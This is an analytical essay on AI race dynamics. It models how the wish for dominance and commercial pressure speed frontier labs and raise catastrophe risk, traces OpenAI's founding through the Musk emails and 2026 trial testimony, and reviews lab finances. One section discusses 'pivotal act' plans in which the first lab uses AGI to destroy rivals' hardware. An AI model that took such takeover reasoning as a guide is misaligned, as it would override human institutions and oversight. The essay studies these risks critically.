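Without the contest, the hurdle would fall to 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Without the hazard externality, each lab would count all the harm it does to the others, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25 + 2.5, or 2.75. Labs would then put 3.1 percent of their compute into research, with a 33 percent probability of catastrophe. Without either, the hurdle would be 0.25, as under the common rule.

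The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points if it is done first, but only 27 if it is done second.

### Taking dominance out of the prize

The order of removal matters inside the prize too, once the prize has two parts. The split that follows is an illustration added to Gan's model, with invented fractions. Suppose dominance makes up two thirds of the prize, so that each lab values the chance to rule at 2B and the commercial victory at B. Now suppose all three labs lose interest in ruling and go on competing for customers. The prize falls from 3B to B, its share of everything at stake falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the hurdle becomes

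0.75 + 15 × 0.25 = 4.5 percent a month.

Gan's results for a contest half as decisive over the original prize also apply here, because the hurdle is the same. Labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research, and takeoff would last 29.4 months, with a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. In this example, the desire for dominance shortens takeoff by about 11 months and adds 26 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

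If dominance is only one third of the prize, removing it leaves 2B and a hurdle of 6.75 percent. Gan has a case close to this one. To test the assumption about speed, Gan recalculated κ for labs that put 25 percent of their compute into research, which implies a hurdle of 6.83 percent. At 6.75 percent, labs would therefore put slightly less than 25 percent of their compute into research. Takeoff would last a little over 22 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be just under 66 percent.

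| Size of prize | Hurdle (% a month) | Added by the last B | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 55 | 12% |
| B | 4.5 | 3.75 | 29.4 | 49% |
| 2B | 6.75 | 2.25 | about 22 | about 66% |
| 3B | 8.25 | 1.5 | 18 | 75% |

Each additional B of prize raises the hurdle by less than the one before, and a fourth would add only 1.1 points. This is because a lab weighs what it might win by hurrying against what it would lose in a catastrophe, and a larger prize increases both. At this κ, the contest could add at most 15 points to the hurdle, however large the prize.

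It follows that the effect of the wish to rule depends on whether the commercial prize is there too. We can repeat the split in the other order, taking away the commercial part first and dominance last:

| Share of prize that is dominance | Delay from removing it while the commercial prize remains | Delay from removing it after the commercial prize has gone |
|---|---|---|
| One third | about 4 months (18 to 22) | about 26 months (29.4 to 55) |
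| Two thirds | about 11 months (18 to 29.4) | about 33 months (22 to 55) |

The right-hand column estimates the effect of dominance alone, which is large even if dominance is only a third of the prize. The middle column is more relevant to a lab deciding today whether to give up the aim of dominance, because the lab will still have customers. The whole contest takes 37 months off takeoff. If two thirds of the prize is dominance, giving it up restores 11 of those months, and the remaining commercial third still accounts for the other 26.

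The example also treats a lab as one person. In a real company, the founder might get to rule while shareholders and employees share the money. The fraction that matters reflects the values of whoever sets the lab's pace. A founder with firm control of the board might value dominance more than the company's entire business, while a pension fund that owns shares presumably places no value on it.

### A larger prize or a more decisive contest

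So far dominance has only added to the prize, but it could also raise κ. In an ordinary software market, a company that arrives six months late can win customers back with a better product. If the first lab to finish could use its system to shut the others down, a late lab would have no second chance, and a small head start would be worth far more. A lab that expects a decisive strategic advantage should therefore act as if κ were high.

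Doubling κ raises the hurdle from 8.25 to 15.75 percent, as much as an infinitely large prize would at the original κ. A higher κ can also affect a lab that has no wish to rule. If such a lab thinks the winner could lock everyone else out of the market, it will hurry to protect its business. Its head could sincerely renounce world domination and still believe this, in which case the prize would shrink but κ would not change.

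Nobody can tell these two routes apart by watching how fast labs go. At a given speed and level of danger, the hurdle reveals only the product κπ, which in Gan's case is 3.75 percent a month. Many pairs of numbers give that product, and they lead to different estimates of what would happen if labs gave up dominance. The table supposes in each case that dominance is two thirds of the prize:

| κ | A one-year lead multiplies the odds by | Size of prize | Hurdle today (% a month) | Hurdle without dominance (% a month) |
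|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 9B | 8.25 | 5.75 |
| 0.075 | 2.5 | 3B | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | B | 8.25 | 3.75 |

Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that takeoff would last roughly 25, 29 and 32 months without dominance, compared with 18 months in all three cases today. The wish to rule matters least in the top row, where the prize is largest. So if superintelligence is worth vastly more than any existing business, this model gives reason to expect that removing part of the prize will change little.

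Polborn's model works differently but gives a similar result. Players choose how many restraints to put on a dangerous technology. Fewer restraints make a player stronger, and the danger depends on the player with the fewest. Again, the incentive to take risks depends on the prize multiplied by a measure of how decisive strength is, and a larger prize has a diminishing effect. In Polborn's simplest example, if two players each value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and being 10 percent stronger improves a player's odds of winning by a third, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. Doubling the prize raises it to 12 percent, and doubling the decisiveness raises it to 12.5 percent.

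These figures describe the safest outcome the players could sustain. Maximum recklessness is always possible too, since nobody gains by being careful when someone else isn't. Polborn shows that if the contest is decisive enough, maximum recklessness is the only possible outcome, even if the prize is tiny compared with the loss. In that case, a modest commercial advantage would produce the same behaviour as a chance to rule the world.

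### When more ambition adds nothing

In Gan's model, safety research always takes 5 percent of a lab's compute, which leaves at most 95 percent for capabilities. Labs reach this limit if the contest is twice as decisive as in the main case, or if the prize is 9B instead of 3B. Takeoff then lasts 14.6 months and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. The hurdle can keep rising after that, but labs have no more compute to move into capabilities.

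We can calculate a case like the overdetermined data centre. Suppose the prize is 9B and a third of it is dominance. Removing that third lowers the hurdle from 12 percent to 10.75. Gan's four-lab race is already at the limit with a hurdle of 10.6 percent, so these labs stay at the limit too. Giving up an ambition worth three times their entire business does not lengthen takeoff.

If dominance makes up two thirds of the 9B prize, removing it returns the labs to the main case, and takeoff lengthens from 14.6 months to 18. The labs give up 6B and slow by less than four months, whereas in the earlier example they gave up 2B and slowed by 11 months. They slow less here because the remaining commercial prize is still 3B.

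Labs could also reach the limit for reasons unrelated to the prize. If full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months instead of 18 and κ stays the same, they race at 95 percent research in the main case. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger into fewer months, so a lab gains less by delaying. Labs also race at 95 percent if safety research is only three quarters as productive as Gan assumes. Real companies probably hit a limit well below 95 percent, because they need paying customers to finance their chips.

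Saturation applies only to how a lab divides its compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs want, so the model leaves out founders whose vision persuades investors to fund more chips. A company that already devotes every spare processor to research could still speed up by raising another $50 billion. If ambition helps to raise money, it could add to the race even after the research share has stopped rising.

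### How the assumptions affect the estimate

The assumed speed of takeoff has little effect on the estimated delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the 50 percent research share with what is known about real companies. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development, and Anthropic about 60 percent. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and the company's own use of its models. If the labs in the race model put 75 percent into research, takeoff would last just under 16 months. Removing a dominance share of two thirds would lengthen it to about 28 months, a delay of 12 months compared with 11 at the 50 percent research share.

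The assumed danger matters much more. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent to labs at full speed, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain why they don't wait. Removing the contest entirely would then lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 33, compared with 55 in the main case. Dominance is only part of the prize, so it would account for less than that 15-month difference.

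If the risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent research, which leaves nothing for the contest to explain. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 percent. The estimate that matters here, though, is the one held by the people who run the labs, because it determines how much safety they think they can gain by waiting. A lab head who puts the risk at 10 percent might race this hard even if there were no prize. One who sincerely puts it at 75 percent must want the prize very badly, though that prize could still be money rather than dominance.

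The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers during takeoff. Gan sets κ to account for whatever impatience and the hazard externality don't explain, so any other reason to hurry is counted as part of the contest. Suppose finishing a month sooner brought a lab 1 percent more in sales, because it could use its research chips to serve customers. With three labs, the extra sales would account for 3 points of the hurdle, leaving 4.5 for the contest instead of 7.5. Removing two thirds of the prize would then lower the hurdle only to 6 percent.

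Revenue could also make labs more careful, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster would end the firms' profits. In Gan's model, a lab with a more valuable existing business has a larger B. If B doubled while the prize stayed the same, the hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 5.75 percent.

The labs also cannot choose how much safety research to do. Serving customers earns them nothing in the model, so if they had the choice they would take compute from customers and use it for safety. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share at 5 percent. When Gan raises it to 10 percent for every lab, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 59 percent, because the danger is lower and a month of delay is worth less. The risk falls only to 67.5 percent. A real lab that wanted to rule might instead take compute from safety, as teams with high enmity do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.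 That would make the race more dangerous without making it look faster.

Finally, Gan's three labs all want the same things, so the split-prize example removes the wish to rule from all of them at once, but perhaps only one lab has it. In Polborn's model, the player who values winning most sets the level of risk for everyone, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than the most reckless player. In the two-player example, if one player values winning at 0.2 and the other at 0.1, the probability of catastrophe is 12 percent, the same as if both valued it at 0.2. That probability could fall to 6.7 percent if the first player valued winning less, but it would stay at 12 percent even if the second stopped caring about winning.

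## Tracing how fear of a rival's dominance brought in new developers

Gan's model starts with three labs already racing, so it leaves out why they entered. One possible reason is fear of another developer's dominance. In Gan's main case, a third lab shortens takeoff by almost ten months, so if that fear created even one extra lab, it sped up the race in a way that splitting the prize doesn't capture.

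OpenAI's founding in 2015 is the best case to study. Nobody was selling anything close to AGI, and armies had shown little interest in it, so motives for building it other than fear of a rival's dominance were about as weak as they have ever been. The founders' private emails are also public, largely because Elon Musk, one of the co-founders, sued the company in 2024.

### How far to trust founders' words

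In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman exchanged drafts of OpenAI's public announcement. In his draft, Musk promised that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". This may not show his motive, because in the same email he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Less than a month later another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. Anyone who read only the public statements would have overestimated the founders' commitment to openness.

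The private emails are better evidence, especially those from before the founders fell out, but their writers still wanted things from each other. When Altman first proposed the project to Elon Musk, he had good reason to mention Google, because Musk was rich and had lost DeepMind to Google after trying to buy it the year before.

The parties to the lawsuit also chose what to emphasise. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published emails alongside a timeline in which Musk demands "absolute control" in the autumn of 2017. Musk did write in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he added that this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a large board.

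Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to act on them or admits something embarrassing in making them. The OpenAI emails contain a few of each kind.

### The emails, 2015 to 2018

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he said, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

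Altman's stated motive was almost purely defensive, since he justified a second project by the existence of Google's. But he didn't explain what was wrong with Google. He may have feared that it would rule the world, that it would be careless, or just that somebody else would get there before him.

A month later he proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The aim was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. If the first general AI had brought a decisive strategic advantage, this committee could have become a singleton, even though its members wanted to spread power widely.

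Fear of looking weak beside Google also led the founders to promise more money. In November Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave $38 million, a substantial donation but a small part of the promised sum, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

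The day after OpenAI launched, it raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. The link between fear and spending is clearest in February 2016, when Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new researchers and Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

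By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computers. Sutskever's plan for that July included a step to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. So within two years of founding OpenAI to prevent one lab's dominance, they were seeking a commanding lead of their own. Musk also pointed to another rival that month, forwarding an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggesting that it might be a further reason to change course.

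The founders agreed to create a for-profit company, then argued about who would control it. On 20 September Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. But the structure under discussion gave Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that control, but had shown in the negotiations how much it mattered to him.

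This email is the most useful of them all as evidence, because its writers risked losing their main donor by sending it. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. The email also shows that the founders feared a dictatorship by one of their own as well as by Google.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, soon after writing that the company was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. The fear also led to talk of holding a rival back. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* quotes an email from that month in which Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to find some way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could. By December he gave OpenAI zero chance of mattering next to DeepMind without far more money and a dramatic change in execution.

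### What Hassabis wanted

Musk's phrase about "one mind" had some basis. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quoted in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis as sharing the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Here the word means a single project, not a single ruler. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build superintelligence without competitors pressing them to hurry. But if they had succeeded, someone would have had to decide what to do with the superintelligence, and Musk had no reason to think he would be that person.

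Before OpenAI's launch, Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed a competitor, which Hassabis saw as a double-cross. His attempt to include outsiders may have helped one of them decide to compete.

Hassabis thought the new lab's approach was dangerous too. In January 2016 Musk received a message warning him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is redacted in the court copy, but Digitpatrox identifies him as Hassabis. Each man could sincerely believe he was the careful one, because Musk worried about a single private project while Hassabis worried about giving everyone the means to build something dangerous.

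### Testimony in 2026

The founders described these events under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with nothing to counterbalance it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also gave a more personal reason, saying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'" (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Page, a co-founder of Google, had supposedly told him that it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived.

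The story of Musk's quarrel with Page shows why sworn testimony needs checking against dates. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, places the quarrel in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. The New York Times has placed it at a birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the project and Musk had agreed to its outline. The quarrel may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but on either date it is hard to see it as the reason OpenAI exists. It was also more about Page's indifference to human survival than about any plan of his to rule.

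Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This complicates the idea that fear of a leader produces challengers, since a big lead can also persuade people that competing is pointless. Altman also testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

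No court has ruled on whose account of the founding is true. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case without a decision on the merits. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The witnesses had a great deal at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk was seeking tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

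The testimony is most convincing where the opponents agree. Musk, Altman and Brockman disputed who had betrayed whom, but all three described Google's lead as a central concern from the beginning. The lead they feared was at least real. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* recounts that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015.

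### Would OpenAI exist without the fear?

Fear of a rival's dominance came before OpenAI, and the founders cited it when they made decisions about money and staff. To show that this fear created OpenAI, we would also need to know that OpenAI would not have been founded without it.

Expected profit is a poor explanation of OpenAI's founding. The founders began with a nonprofit, and investors at the time were reluctant to fund AGI. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, had stopped investing in it by late 2012, partly because it cost too much. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 largely to get enough compute. Ordinary technology companies valued AI researchers and often paid them more than OpenAI did. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year, compared with OpenAI's $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator.

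Money mattered more to the founders by 2017. In the September email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier. Local News Matters describes a proposal they made that autumn, which would have given each of them 11 percent of the new company and Musk a bare majority. So the profit motive influenced the founders before OpenAI had much to sell, but only after they had started it.

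Scientific curiosity is a better explanation than fear of Google for why researchers joined OpenAI. Mallaby quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton admitting that he kept working on a technology he feared because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Curiosity alone doesn't explain why Sutskever left Google, where he had far more computers. According to Mallaby, he loved OpenAI's respect for engineers, which might explain his move without any fear of Google, but not why Musk and Altman wanted to pay for a new lab.

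Personal ambition is much harder to rule out. Someone who only wanted to prevent Google's dominance should have been satisfied with any trustworthy group that could balance it. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and to control OpenAI in 2017, and he withdrew his support when he didn't get his way. Mallaby's harsh verdict on the DeepMind bid is that if Musk couldn't build AI, he wanted nobody to. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested at the trial that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge.

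A more charitable reading is that Musk had reason to think OpenAI was too poor to balance Google without him. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then working for him at Tesla, had told him that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't reach the necessary scale. In a later email to the video-game executive Gabe Newell, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and would try to provide one through Tesla.

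Fear and ambition can be hard to separate, even in one's own mind, because someone who trusts nobody else with AGI will see every other project as a threat. But reassurance would ease the fear without satisfying the ambition. A binding promise from Google to share control of AGI might have kept Musk out of the race if he only feared Google, but not if he wanted to be the one in charge.

The emails make it likely that fear of Google's dominance led to OpenAI's founding in 2015, with Musk's money and the explicit goal of building AGI. They don't show that without that fear there would be no race in 2026. Other people were bound to notice what neural networks could do, and some of them would have wanted to sell it. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, and argues that Altman and Musk set it off for reasons that had nothing to do with China. Both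 could be partly right if the fear brought the race forward by several years.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's founding partly fits this pattern. Seven former leaders of OpenAI started the company (Fortune, 2026). Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had left because he had his own vision of how to build AI responsibly, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. Distrust of an existing developer produced another developer, much as it had in 2015. But Amodei's explanation is closer to a charge of carelessness than to a fear that OpenAI wanted to rule the world. He gave this explanation years after leaving, when he ran a competitor that needed to recruit researchers. No comparable set of emails from the time of the split has come out in court.

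xAI, which Musk started in March 2023, looks more like a repeat of OpenAI. He had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight, but now he wanted to counter it too. In a television interview that April, he presented his plan as a third option beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft.

By 2023, Musk had other reasons to start xAI. In October 2022 he had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", after he had provided almost all its early money. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that language models could attract customers. A wealthy entrepreneur might have started an AI company in 2023 without fearing anyone's dominance, so xAI's founding is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's that this fear brings in new developers.

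Musk's testimony suggests that xAI was not a bid for supremacy. Robertson (2026), reporting live from the courtroom, wrote that he described xAI as one of several companies working towards AGI and probably not the one that would win. A founder who expects to lose may still want to limit the winner's power or earn a share of the market. But Musk also had a reason to sound modest, because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission for money while his own company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was preparing to sell shares.

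### When a plan to end the race starts one

Hassabis frightened Musk without proposing to use force. Some people in AI safety have gone further and argued that the first lab to build safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others, which they call a pivotal act. Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning to do this makes the race worse.

The reasoning Critch attacks has three steps. First, AGI could cause human extinction if people build it carelessly. Second, if the first group to build it safely allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch roughly accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. He argues that a company will develop alarming capabilities long before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate them to neutral but influential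 outsiders, who can then help with regulation. He objects only to AI developers being the ones who plan to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, not to humanity having ways to do so.

He describes two ways the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. First, it turns competition into a winner-takes-all contest, because every other lab must hurry if it wants any say over the future or any chance to apply its own ideas about safety. Second, it frightens people at those labs. Employees who change jobs take news of the plan with them, and their new colleagues may fear for their physical safety as well as their data centres. People inside the lab with the plan will feel pressure to act before a competitor can stop them.

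In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear would count as higher enmity, because losing to a rival that intends to destroy your hardware is worse than losing to one that lets you stay in business. If this fear raised the enmity between the two laboratories in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.7, the risk of disaster would rise from 38 to 64 percent, even though neither had become keener to win for its own sake. The model does not account for any danger that the winner's pivotal act might later prevent.

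The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that once many groups have the code for AGI, one of them will destroy the world within a few months or years unless an earlier builder takes some drastic action, called a pivotal act. He argues that if a weaker measure were enough, people could take it now without superintelligence, and he knows of none that would work. This is a reason to plan a pivotal act even if Critch is right that planning one speeds everybody up, but it doesn't show that the speedup is small.

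Others objected to treating such plans as unmentionable, since people who hold them would then hide their views. That would make the labs' fear of each other harder to reduce, because they can't reassure each other about intentions that nobody will discuss. In his follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching safety through many actions by many institutions. Yudkowsky replied that Critch's own example, a kind of immune system against dangerous AI, would still require steps far outside what is politically acceptable.

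Critch offers no measurements, and in 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to have the plan he was criticising. His argument is therefore a warning about what such a plan would do, and it can't explain why those companies were already racing. The founding of OpenAI indirectly supports his warning. If even the hope for a single cooperative project alarmed Musk, an openly hostile plan would presumably alarm people more.

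### The race after the original fear

A lab founded out of fear of a rival can outlast that fear. Musk, who had been the most frightened of Google, had left OpenAI's board by early 2018, but the organisation still had its researchers, its goal and a need for much more money. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Investors and employees who wanted those returns had a reason to support the lab whether or not they worried about Hassabis. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause hysteresis.

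The labs then began reacting to one another. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so without OpenAI there would have been no such rumour. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, the incentives to proceed gradually "crumbled". Hassabis, whose supposed plan for domination had helped to start OpenAI, was now hurrying to catch up with it, and five months after ChatGPT's release he told Mallaby that "this is wartime".

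Hassabis doesn't seem to have become more eager to compete. In April 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that getting AGI safely over the line was much more important than the commercial race. In August he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, while Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). OpenAI was still heading for a sale of shares, as were Anthropic and the Musk company that owns xAI, which suggests that fear of Hassabis was no longer driving OpenAI.

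The fear may also have shifted to new rivals instead of fading. In its 2024 account of its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI called it "critical" for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. That implies a different rival from the one Altman named in 2015, and one more politically useful to a company that needs the government's goodwill. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a statement expresses a new fear or gives an established business a respectable reason to continue.

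Removing the fear of a rival's dominance would have a different effect now than in 2015. Back then, a convincing promise by Google to share control of AGI might have kept a new developer from forming. Today's developers already have employees, lenders and customers, so the same promise would probably do less to stop them. It could still discourage a new entrant, such as a billionaire or a government that distrusts every existing lab and is considering building its own.

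## Estimating what revenue and investment explain alone

OpenAI's founders started with no prospect of revenue, but in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion. With that much money at stake, developers might move as fast as they do even if nobody wanted or feared a singleton.

### Revenue, losses and commitments in late 2026

Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares in November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) goes through them. OpenAI is still private, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of what the company told investors.

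| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay and a large charitable charge. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

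Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

According to Amodei, the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart. The companies' sales rankings can change almost as quickly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter, when its revenue grew 144 percent. OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's growth to demand for its newer models and business products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had meanwhile compared less well with its rivals' for a time (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

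### How customers, contracts, debt and shares reward speed

When a rival releases a better model, Anthropic has less time to respond than a company that sells AI by the month or year, because customers who pay by use can send their next request to another company's model. Such customers provided 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

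Companies also have a reason to move fast if they expect to keep the customers they win. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic must win business customers quickly and become so much a part of their work that leaving would be costly. So companies have to hurry while customers can still switch easily, especially if they expect switching to become hard.

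But customers don't always want the most powerful model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A company that cared only about profit might respond to cheap rivals by making its existing models cheaper to run, which would do less to bring superintelligence closer than building more powerful ones.

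Compute contracts add pressure because a developer has to order capacity before it knows what it will sell. If it orders too little, it has to rent chips at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that this cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it orders too much, it still has to pay, and it needs models good enough that customers will pay to use the extra capacity.

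Anthropic is less locked in than its total commitment suggests. It rents two clusters of data centres from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. The contract would cost about $45 billion if it ran its full term, but Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice.

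Debt is less flexible, since lenders expect payment on fixed dates whether or not a model is ready. Much of the borrowing is also hard to see. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, and the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Anthropic's suppliers therefore have their own reasons to want it to keep growing. Amazon has promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, though as much as $20 billion of that depends on milestones. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*).

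A company needs money to pay these bills, and it could earn it by moving chips from research to serving customers. The bills lead to faster research only if the company expects customers to stop buying its current models soon.

A company planning to sell shares has a reason to move fast, because investors pay more for a company that is ahead and growing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, exceeding OpenAI's for the first time, and filed for a public listing days later (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026)). The listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Once a company is listed, a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise new capital and reduces the wealth of staff who own shares.

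But shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to go faster. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance investors' interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

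Anthropic could also afford to wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without selling anything. OpenAI, which lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in, is probably under more financial pressure. Anthropic's founders have real freedom to choose their pace, so their motives could affect it.

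### A commercial baseline

We can use these figures to adjust Gan's model, in which a racing hurdle of 8.25 percent a month keeps three labs at full speed. Gan assumes that labs discount the future by only 3 percent a year, but investors in a risky company want a much higher return. If they want 15 percent a year, a month's delay lowers the present value of a lab's payoff by 1.25 percent. With three labs, discounting then contributes 3.75 points to the hurdle instead of 0.75.

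Lost customers could account for more. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter works out to about 13.6 percent a month. If releasing a model late set its growth back by a month and it never caught up, its revenue would stay about 12 percent below where it would have been. If it won back nearly all of that and permanently lost only 1 percent of everything at stake, that would explain another 3 points, leaving 1.5 for the contest over the prize.

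If two thirds of the prize is dominance, removing dominance cuts the prize's share of everything at stake from 0.5 to 0.25. The contest's part of the hurdle would then fall from 1.5 percentage points to 0.75, and the whole hurdle only from 8.25 to 7.5 percent. Takeoff would last about 20 months instead of 18. In the original version of the model, removing the same share of the prize delayed takeoff by 11 months.

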